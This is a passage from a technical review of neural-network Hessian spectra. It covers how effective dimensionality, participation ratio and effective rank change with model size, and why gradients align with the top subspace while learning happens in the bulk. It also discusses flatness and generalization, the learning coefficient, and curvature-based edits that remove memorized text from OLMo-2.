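Maddox and colleagues varied the width of the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to reach near-zero training loss, effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as width increased further.

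They also varied the width and depth of a simpler convolutional network, from about 100,000 to 1.6 million parameters. Among the networks with low training loss, wide, shallow ones had high effective dimensionality, and extra depth lowered it. Two networks with the same number of parameters could therefore have quite different effective dimensionalities.

Effective dimensionality may fall with width partly because the eigenvalues shrink, since it compares each eigenvalue with a constant a. With cross-entropy, the eigenvalues of G shrink as predictions approach certainty, and wider networks fit their training labels more closely. In the earlier spectrum with ten outliers of 10 and a million bulk eigenvalues of 0.0001, effective dimensionality at a = 1 is 109. If every eigenvalue shrinks tenfold, it drops to 15, while PR and effective rank are unchanged.

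Comparing networks at equal training loss would remove much of this effect. Setting *a* to a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue would remove the effect of overall scale completely. Without one of these checks, the ResNet-18 result is good evidence that effective dimensionality at a fixed *a* falls with width, but weak evidence that the curvature is concentrated in fewer directions.

More data has the opposite effect from a larger model. When Maddox and colleagues added observations one at a time to a linear regression with 200 features, the effective dimensionality of its Hessian rose towards a limit. If a model and its dataset grow together, the two effects oppose each other, and the image experiments cannot show which is larger.

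### Participation ratio along gradient directions

Calvo trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10. As the width rose from 64 to 512 units, the participation ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.3, roughly as width to the power 0.13.

This is not the PR of the full Hessian. Calvo's method has four steps:

1. Take the loss gradient for one layer's weight matrix and arrange it as a matrix of the same shape.
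2. Find its singular vectors. Each pair, uₖ and vₖ, defines one direction in the layer's parameter space, the matrix uₖvₖᵀ.
3. Measure the curvature hₖ along each leading direction with an exact Hessian-vector product.
4. Compute PR from these curvatures.

These directions are generally not eigenvectors of the Hessian, so the values hₖ are not its eigenvalues. The PR computed from them also cannot exceed the number of directions. Calvo typically used 20 directions to fit the decay of the gradient's singular values. If a layer's Hessian had 1,000 equal eigenvalues, its true PR would be 1,000, but the PR computed from 20 curvatures would be at most 20.

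The choice of directions tends to make the participation ratio (PR) of the curvature small. In convolutional layers, Calvo found that the curvature hₖ is roughly proportional to the square of the gradient's k-th singular value, and squaring makes a few large values dominate. In one ResNet layer with 256 directions, the PR was 37.4 for the gradient and 1.2 for the curvature.

An appendix describes the width experiment in one sentence, without giving the number of directions or training runs. The main text discusses the experiment alongside curvature but does not specify which PR it measured. Both PR values lie above the range Calvo gives for curvature elsewhere (1.0 to 1.8) and within the range for gradients (1.8 to 58). The result fits the prediction that PR stays bounded in wide networks with a fixed number of outputs, but is too indirect to confirm that prediction.

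### Leading eigenvectors and large weights

In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) computed more than 1,000 eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian for networks with over 10 million parameters. Their method multiplies the Hessian by random vectors and reconstructs the leading eigenvectors from the products. The random vectors can all be drawn in advance, whereas in the Lanczos method each product depends on the one before.

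To test whether the sharpest directions involve the largest weights, they took the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude and calculated the average share of the eigenvectors' squared entries that falls on the k largest weights. This share, which they call the overlap, is 1 if the eigenvectors involve only those weights, and k/P on average if the two sets are unrelated, where P is the total number of weights.

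The overlap was consistently above chance, and was up to 1,000 times chance for an ImageNet classifier with over 11 million parameters. Fernandez and colleagues report that the effect is stronger in larger networks.

Part of that increase follows from how the ratio is defined. The overlap cannot exceed 1, so its ratio to chance cannot exceed P/k. Their smallest example is a digit classifier with 7,030 parameters and k = 350, which limits the ratio to 20. With 11 million parameters and k = 1,000, the limit is 11,000. An overlap of 9% would be about 1,000 times chance in the larger network but less than twice chance in the smaller one. The two networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

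The overlap also depends on the coordinates, because enlarging one ReLU layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's to compensate can reduce the first layer's curvature without changing the network's function. The finding therefore applies to networks initialized and trained in the usual way. It is about where the leading eigenvectors lie, not how many directions account for the curvature.

### Rounding error in the Pythia models

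Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data, which makes it well suited to studying the effects of model size. Finzi and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For the two smallest models, they interpolated between checkpoints. They rounded the weights to four bits and measured how much the loss rose, leaving out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to round properly. The loss rose less in larger models, although they describe the effect as modest with the rounding method they used.

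To explain why larger models tolerate rounding better, they turned to the Hessian. For an idealized rounding method and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, the increase in loss is at most a slowly growing factor times

2^(−2b) (Σ√λ)² / P,

where b is the number of bits per parameter. The number of bits needed for a given increase in loss therefore falls with size if Σ√λ grows more slowly than √P.

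The square of this sum, (Σ√λ)², equals the trace multiplied by D_q at q = ½, a count of directions that gives small eigenvalues even more influence than the effective rank does. The argument therefore depends on the small eigenvalues, which are the hardest part of the spectrum to measure.

Finzi and colleagues measured the spectrum only for the 70-million-parameter model. They inferred from the spectrum's rapid decay that Σ√λ grows more slowly than P. But their own condition is stricter. For example, a sum that grows as P^0.7 grows more slowly than P but fails the condition because it grows faster than √P.

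If the eigenvalues follow a power law, with the k-th equal to k^(−s) and s below 2, then Σ√λ grows as P^(1−s/2), and the condition holds only if s is above 1. Meterez and colleagues measured exponents of 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H in the tail of their language model's spectrum. If these exponents held across the whole spectrum, the bound on the number of bits would rise by about 0.07 for G and 0.6 for H with every tenfold increase in parameters. The bound could still fall if the eigenvalues as a whole shrink in larger models, but the measurements cover only one model size, so they can't be used to check this.

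Negative eigenvalues are also a problem because their square roots are not real. Finzi and colleagues added a constant c to every eigenvalue, just large enough to raise the most negative one to zero. This also raises the near-zero bulk to about c, so Σ√λ becomes roughly P√c. To meet the condition, c would have to fall faster than 1/P as models grow. Larger Pythia models have smaller measured rounding error, but the connection to the Hessian spectrum remains a hypothesis.

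### Pythia at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters

Granziol and Juarev measured the Hessian spectra of Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using the same method and text source. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of full language-model Hessians, but it covers only two sizes and doesn't report a count of directions or negative mass. The larger model's spectrum changed little as the finite-difference step ε went from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The smaller model's spectrum showed clear outliers over the same range, with modest differences near 10⁻³. They conclude that global measures of curvature become more stable in larger models.

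The difference is small and may have a simpler cause. At the same ε, the typical change per parameter, ε/√P, is about three times smaller in the larger model. A fairer test would also match ε/√P, or find the full range of ε that works for each model and compare the ranges.

Granziol and Juarev also say that larger models are more stable when the amount of data changes, but the data test they describe used only the smaller model. A spectrum can also vary less with a numerical setting without having a different shape. The experiment is better evidence that the same step sizes can work at both scales than it is for any claim about how curvature changes with size.

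### Curvature during loss deceleration

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, 2025) trained language models with 14 to 472 million parameters and also used published training runs of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Early in training, every model's loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, which they call loss deceleration. The next table gives the loss and training step at this point, and the percentage by which the loss then falls with each doubling of training steps, calculated from their fitted rates.

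| Model | Loss at deceleration | Step | Fall in loss per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.9% |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 4,600 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 7 billion | 2.64 | 4,600 | 3.6% |

They attribute the slowdown to conflict between training examples. A step that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others, so the changes partly cancel. If half of the total change cancels, the net improvement is half of what it could be. If 95% cancels, the net improvement is a twentieth of what it could be, which is ten times smaller than in the first case.

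Rising sharpness could in principle cause conflicts between tokens, because a step could overshoot the minimum for some tokens but not for others. To check this, Mircea and colleagues evaluated the loss at points along the optimizer's next update and fitted a parabola to the values. The fitted curvature peaked before the deceleration and then fell, which is evidence against this explanation.

This is curvature in a single direction, averaged over a stretch of the loss, and it can fall while the largest eigenvalue stays the same. The measurements show how it changes over training, not how it depends on model size. The result still matters for comparing model sizes because, at step 5,000, the 472-million-parameter model had already decelerated and the 14-million-parameter model had not. Measurements at that step would therefore compare different stages of training.

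### Single models with 12 to 70 billion parameters

Granziol measured the Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. On Wikipedia text, the estimates were about −82,000 for the most negative eigenvalue and 21,000 for the largest positive one. On news articles, they were about −72,000 and 24,000. The most negative eigenvalue was thus three to four times as large in magnitude as the largest positive one. In the models of Cai and colleagues, which have 43 to 787 million parameters, it was generally less than a tenth as large.

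This cannot be attributed to size, because Cai and colleagues measured models during pretraining, while the 70-billion-parameter model had gone through further training for a different purpose. The number of Lanczos steps and the text also differed.

In Granziol's results for a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the estimated negative curvature depended on the text used. On the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, the negative eigenvalues disappeared from the estimated spectrum when Granziol used more of the data. On Wikipedia text, more data made all the eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. Granziol used 20 Lanczos steps, so the estimates could have missed negative eigenvalues smaller in magnitude than roughly 1% of the largest eigenvalue. Granziol describes the Wikipedia text as data that the model was not trained on, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so this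 may not be a contrast between seen and unseen text.

The published estimates for the 70-billion-parameter model also give a rough signed PR of about 40 million on Wikipedia text and about 40 on news articles. Nearly all of this millionfold difference comes from the single estimate that represents the bulk, which is 0.0145 on Wikipedia text and 0.0000011 on news articles. Multiplied by 70 billion eigenvalues, 0.0145 gives a trace of about a billion. But float32 rounding of a number near 82,000 is about 0.01, so the 0.0145 may be only rounding error. Neither PR can be used as a point on a curve of PR against model size.

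Individual entries of the Hessian are also hard to compare across models. In one randomly chosen column, 87.5% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁹ for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 37% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. In five other columns of the same Pythia model, the figure ranged from 50% to 88%, so the choice of column matters as much as the choice of model. The average squared entry is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by P², so the entries shrink as P grows unless the eigenvalues grow. More entries therefore fall below a fixed threshold and count as zero in a larger model, even if the nonzero eigenvalues stay the same.

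The 120-billion-parameter model is another isolated case, with the numerical problems already described.

### The missing series

Some studies of model size report the participation ratio (PR) and effective rank of matrices other than the Hessian. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses PR and an entropy-based rank to measure how the internal activations of a language model's feed-forward layers spread over the available dimensions as the layers become wider. Neither measure can exceed the layer's width. A layer could use more of its dimensions while the curvature of the loss became more concentrated, or the reverse.

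Cai and colleagues measured language models of several sizes, but they compared only the most negative eigenvalue with the largest one, which does not give the number of negative eigenvalues or their sum.

Meterez and colleagues studied a single model size and found that the preconditioned versions of G and H agreed best among the largest eigenvalues at small and medium batch sizes, but in the tail at the largest batch size. Developers usually train larger models with larger batches, so in a series of models of increasing size, the relation between G and H could appear to change with size when batch size is the cause.

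Much of the missing series could be measured. For a spectrum like the one in the worked example, a hundred random vectors give a good estimate of PR and take as much compute as 200 gradients over the chosen text. Measuring negative mass at a threshold of 0.001 takes nearly a hundred Lanczos steps with reorthogonalization. This is practical for the smaller Pythia models but demanding at 12 billion parameters, where storing the vectors in float32 would take about 4.6 terabytes. Effective rank would be the hardest of the three to measure at any model size.

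### What rises, falls or stays level

| Quantity | Change with size | Models | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of outliers | Level | Digit classifiers, 10 to 70 hidden units | Same 1,000 images, step size and iterations | Sagun and colleagues |
| Fraction of eigenvalues below zero | Level, so their number rises | The same classifiers | The same; no threshold | Sagun and colleagues |
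| Effective dimensionality | Falls with width | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Same data; only once training loss is near zero | Maddox and colleagues |
| Effective dimensionality | Falls with depth | Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 | Same data; low training loss | Maddox and colleagues |
| PR along gradient directions | Rises from 2.5 to 3.3 | One hidden layer, 64 to 512 units | Same dataset; not the full Hessian | Calvo |
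| Overlap of leading eigenvectors with large weights, relative to chance | Rises | 7,030 to over 11 million parameters | Data and architecture also change; the upper limit rises with P | Fernandez and colleagues |
| Loss added by four-bit rounding | Falls | Pythia, from 70 million parameters, without the 12-billion model | About 20 tokens per parameter; spectrum measured at one size | Finzi and colleagues |
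| Sensitivity of the spectrum to ε | Falls slightly | Pythia, 160 million and 1.4 billion | Same source of text; ε not adjusted for P | Granziol and Juarev |
| PR, effective rank and negative mass of the full Hessian | Unknown | Language models | No series across sizes found | None |

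## What a low effective rank does and does not show

A low effective rank means that a few directions hold most of a network's curvature. It does not show that training takes place in those directions, since training confined to the sharpest directions stalls. It also does not show that the network is simple or will generalize, since networks fitted to random labels also have a few large outlier eigenvalues. The remaining directions can still matter, since deleting flat weight directions from a language model damages its arithmetic.

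### Training inside and outside the top subspace

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured what share of the gradient's squared length lies in the "top subspace", which is spanned by the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. They trained small image classifiers and a ResNet-18 with minibatches, but computed the gradient and Hessian on the whole training set. The share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. After about 100 steps, the top subspace changed little, while the subspace of the next k eigenvectors kept changing.

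They also used a test that needs less computation, the cosine similarity between the gradient g and Hg, which takes one Hessian-vector product. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 across nine settings. They estimated about 0.87 for a random vector in the top subspace, whereas a random vector in the whole space would give almost zero. However, a gradient along a single bulk eigenvector with a small positive eigenvalue would give exactly 1, so the share of the gradient's squared length in the top subspace is better evidence.

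A small step −ηg lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of g lies in the top subspace, steps that use only that part should lower the loss almost as fast. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in the top subspace, but they did not train with the gradient projected onto it.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained small networks on a few thousand digits or CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences, until the gradient's component in the Hessian's top subspace was more than 95% as long as the gradient itself. They then continued training in two ways. Dom-SGD kept only the part of each minibatch gradient inside the top subspace, which they recomputed at every step, while Bulk-SGD kept only the part outside it.

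Dom-SGD stopped lowering the training loss, while Bulk-SGD lowered it as effectively as ordinary SGD despite discarding about nine tenths of the gradient's squared length. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the CIFAR-10 network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn.

The result also holds when several workers train separately and periodically average their weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds that keeping only the bulk part of the averaged step closely matches normal training. The top subspace still matters for stability. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the steps inside it mainly affected how smoothly training ran, while scaling the steps outside it mainly affected speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trains with Bulk-SGD from the start. Bulk-SGD often matched or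 beat SGD's accuracy, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

### Why the gradient can point where little is learned

Song and colleagues explain the result with the loss L = ½(1000x² + y²), where x is the sharp direction and y the flat one. Each step uses one of two "minibatches", whose losses are L + 100xy and L − 100xy, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each step then multiplies x by 0.9 and adds or subtracts 0.01y. The shrinking and the noise balance when x has a typical size of 0.023y, which gives these averages:

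| | Sharp direction x | Flat direction y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gradient's squared length | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of the loss | 34% | 66% |
| Decrease in loss per step, ignoring curvature | 0.0526y² | 0.0001y² |
| Increase from curvature and noise | 0.0526y² | Negligible |
| Net decrease | 0 | 0.0001y² |

The argument from η‖g‖² gives the third row but leaves out the fourth. Along x, each step removes the displacement left by earlier noise and adds new displacement of the same average size. Along y, the decrease in loss is 500 times smaller, but it accumulates. Dom-SGD would leave y fixed, so the loss would stop falling.

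*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step size below which each kind of projected update lowers the expected loss. In this example, the limit is about 0.32 for updates along y and 0.0001 for updates along x, which equals the learning rate in use.

If minibatch noise causes the alignment, the alignment should disappear when training uses the full dataset. When Song and colleagues switched to the full dataset at a small learning rate, the gradient quickly left the top subspace, and it returned when they switched back to minibatches. Full-batch gradients also point into the top subspace at the edge of stability, because the parameters oscillate across the valley. Steps confined to that subspace again failed to lower the loss.

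This also suggests why momentum and Adam help. Momentum cancels steps that keep reversing and accumulates steps that point the same way. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate by dividing the optimizer's movement along each part of the gradient by the size of that part. For a transformer trained by plain gradient descent, the rate was 0.01 in both the top subspace and the bulk. Momentum lowered it to 0.007 in the top subspace and raised it to 0.083 in the bulk. With Adam and momentum, it was 0.0004 in the top subspace and 2.7 in the bulk.

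Training can still succeed in a few well-chosen dimensions. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. The subspace came from previous training trajectories, not from the Hessian. The meaning of "bulk" also varies between papers. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training restricted to the bulk fails, but it defines the bulk as the directions in which a change to the initial weights passes through training almost unchanged.

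### Where a language model's remaining loss lies

For a quadratic loss with positive eigenvalues, the excess loss (the amount above the minimum) is

Σ gᵢ²/(2λᵢ),

where gᵢ is the gradient's component along the i-th eigenvector. Because of the division by λᵢ, a flat direction can hold a lot of the excess loss while contributing little to the gradient.

Meterez and colleagues estimated how the excess loss per eigenvector changes with rank in their 150-million-parameter language model, using Lanczos runs that start from the gradient on the preconditioned matrices at the end of training. In the part of the tail they could resolve, it fell slowly, as rank to a power between −0.1 and −0.2 for G and between −0.3 and −0.6 for H. Theoretical work often assumes a power below −1, which keeps the total finite as models grow.

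If the eigenvalues of G fell as rank to the power −0.96 and the excess loss per eigenvector fell only as rank to the power −0.15 throughout the spectrum, the top 8,192 of 168 million directions would hold 74% of the gradient's squared length but only 0.02% of the excess loss. These figures are not estimates for the model, because the top of its spectrum does not follow the tail's power law. They show that a gradient can be concentrated in a few thousand directions while nearly all the remaining improvement lies in the others.

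### Concentrated curvature and generalization

A network can have a concentrated spectrum without having learned anything general. Gur-Ari and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, so no rule could carry over from the training images to new ones. The network still reached high training accuracy, and its Hessian still had ten large eigenvalues. When they relabelled the digits as odd or even, the Hessian had two. The number of large eigenvalues follows the number of distinct labels, even when the labels are shuffled.

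Wang and Roberts tested a finer measure called SANE, their version of effective dimensionality with a scale tied to the second-largest eigenvalue. Across trained networks, they compared SANE with a version that uses a fixed scale a, and with sharpness. A positive correlation between a measure and validation loss means that networks with higher values tended to do worse on new data.

| Networks | SANE | Fixed a | Sharpness |
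|---|---|---|---|
| 225 on Fashion-MNIST, stopped early | 0.54 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| The same, fully trained | 0.42 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 32 on CIFAR-10, stopped early | 0.92 | −0.67 | −0.61 |
| The same, fully trained | 0.87 | −0.86 | −0.71 |

The SANE values support the idea that networks with fewer effective parameters generalize better. The values computed with a fixed a support the opposite conclusion, and are also inconsistent with the pattern that Maddox and colleagues found as networks widened. The two columns differ only in the choice of scale, which reverses the conclusion here.

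There are other reasons for caution about SANE. The CIFAR-10 values in the table use the last three layers, which hold 86.5% of the parameters, but the output layer alone, which holds 0.2%, gave almost the same correlations. SANE may therefore be tracking something simpler, such as the learning rate, which affects both curvature and validation loss. It also stayed level while networks overfitted and their validation loss rose, so Wang and Roberts recommend combining it with early stopping.

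### The dispute over flatness

Granziol's *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that networks that generalize better should often be sharper. With cross-entropy, larger weights push predictions towards certainty, which shrinks the Hessian. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, limits this shrinkage and usually improves generalization.

The clearest test is logistic regression on handwritten digits, because its loss is convex and so has only one kind of minimum. The last column below is Granziol's mean eigenvalue multiplied by the number of parameters (7,850) and divided by the sharpness.

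| L2 penalty | Validation accuracy | Sharpness | Trace over largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 8.5 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 8.5 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 8.5 |

Accuracy and sharpness rose together, while the effective rank, measured as the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, stayed the same. The penalty scaled up the whole spectrum without making it more or less concentrated, so the effective rank did not reflect the improvement in accuracy either.

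The effect was larger in deep networks. On CIFAR-100, regularization raised the validation accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet from 73.1% to 77.4% and increased the Frobenius norm of its Hessian by a factor of 60. In a VGG-16 network, an adaptive optimizer with weight averaging generalized better than SGD and found a solution almost 40 times as sharp.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) notes that, in a large comparison of generalization measures, those based on flatness correlated most strongly with generalization. It also proposes combining the Hessian with the size of the weights, so that rescaling one layer against another does not change the measure. *FAM* (2023) uses this measure as a penalty during training. Granziol considers the rescaling problem less important because rescaling changes gradients just as much and practitioners keep the parameterization fixed.

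Correcting for weight size does not fully answer Granziol's main objection. For a single weight w with loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ), raising w from 5 to 10 leaves the predicted label unchanged but divides the curvature by 146. Multiplying the curvature by w², the simplest correction, reduces that factor only to 37. As with effective dimensionality, comparing networks at the same training loss would better address the objection.

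### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

The loss can still have a slope along directions with almost no curvature, which is how Bulk-SGD lowers it. Even at a minimum, where the slope is zero, moving along such a direction can raise the loss. For example, the loss x² + y⁴ has a Hessian of rank 1 at its minimum, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but it still rises as y moves away from 0.

The learning coefficient distinguishes directions in which the loss is constant from those in which it rises but has zero curvature at the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^c, apart from logarithmic factors, and c is the learning coefficient. For the loss x² + y⁴, x can range over a distance proportional to ε^(1/2) and y over one proportional to ε^(1/4), so the area is proportional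 to ε^(3/4) and c = ¾. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the area 1,000-fold. If the loss did not depend on y, the area over a fixed range of y would shrink only 100-fold.

For a smooth loss with P parameters and a Hessian of rank r at the minimum,

r/2 ≤ c ≤ r/2 + (P − r)/4.

*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* gives a proof of the upper bound and discusses the lower one, which was already known. Both have short explanations:

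- **Lower bound:** a smooth change of coordinates near the minimum splits the loss into a quadratic part in r variables and a remainder in the others. The coefficients of the two parts add up. Each quadratic variable contributes ½, and the remainder cannot contribute less than zero.
- **Upper bound:** at a minimum, the lowest-order term along a flat direction cannot be cubic, because the loss would then fall on one side. It must be of fourth order or higher, so each flat direction contributes at most ¼.

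For x² + y⁴, the bounds are ½ and ¾, and c equals the upper bound. For an analytic loss, c equals the lower bound when the remainder is zero, meaning that every flat direction belongs to a surface along which the loss is constant. For example, the loss for the model f = uv with target 1 has a Hessian of rank 1 at u = v = 1, and the solutions form a curve, so c = ½.

Arjevani's regression network has 231 parameters, and its Hessian has 120 zero eigenvalues. The remaining rank of 111 puts c between 55.5 and 85.5. The correct value is 55.5, because redundant parameters account for all 120 zeros. If the flat directions came from fourth-order terms instead, a network with the same Hessian would have a c of 85.5, about 50% larger.

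In a trained language model, the rank depends on a cutoff and the weights are not at an exact minimum, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduces an estimator and applies it to networks with up to 100 million parameters. The loss L = x² + y⁴ illustrates the principle. If we sample parameters with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), x² contributes T/2 to the average loss and y⁴ contributes T/4. Dividing the total by T gives the coefficient, ¾.

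Billa used such an estimator to look for early signs of new abilities in a 405,000-parameter transformer. Each estimate took 500 noisy gradient steps around the current weights. The coefficient showed no distinct change before the network learned a new task.

### Deleting flat directions from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what low-curvature directions do by removing them. They used K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix, which equals G for cross-entropy. The edit has four steps:

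1. For one weight matrix, compute the average outer product of its inputs, and the average outer product of the gradients at its outputs.
2. Take an eigenvector v of the first and an eigenvector u of the second. The matrix uvᵀ is one component of the weights, and its approximate curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Rank all the components by curvature, and keep the highest until they hold 60% of the total.
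4. Delete the rest from the weight matrix.

They applied this to two MLP matrices in each of three layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B, using statistics from about 20 million tokens. For comparison, they edited the model using the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weights, which ignores curvature.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages repeated exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
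| Memorized quotations repeated exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions with the source text supplied. It kept 74 to 86% on facts it had to recall, with larger losses on rare facts than on common ones, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

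Merullo and colleagues reconcile this with earlier findings that memorized examples have sharp curvature. They point out that each memorized example is sharp in its own direction, and that averaging over the data dilutes this sharpness. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 1 for every example. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1, so the first direction looks flat even though one example depends on it heavily.

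A low effective rank does not mean that the other directions are disposable, because a direction that is flat on average can still be in use. The evidence that curvature is the best way to find memorized material is weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the SVD edit suppressed memorized text about as well as the curvature edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where its edit left 28% of the quotations intact and the SVD edit left 40%. It also did better in an image transformer trained with 10% random labels, where it raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% for SVD. Merullo and colleagues also needed examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

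K-FAC leaves out R and all curvature between weight matrices, and it treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. The experiment therefore gives no information about negative curvature, and it doesn't show whether ranking the components with the exact Hessian would give the same order.

Other interpretability researchers use flat directions to look for structure in a network. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) starts from the problem that individual weights give a distorted view of the computation, because many different settings of the weights produce the same function. It adapts the theory behind the learning coefficient to networks that are not at a global minimum, and proposes a way to use flat directions to find modules. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for components that one can remove on some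 inputs without changing the result, even if they are necessary for other inputs.

That distinction suggests a direct test of the arithmetic result. For each deleted component, the test would compare the curvature vᵀHv on arithmetic problems with the curvature on ordinary text, where v is the component scaled to length one. If arithmetic relies on narrowly used directions, the curvature should be much higher on the arithmetic problems. Computing vᵀHv with exact Hessian-vector products would make the test independent of K-FAC.
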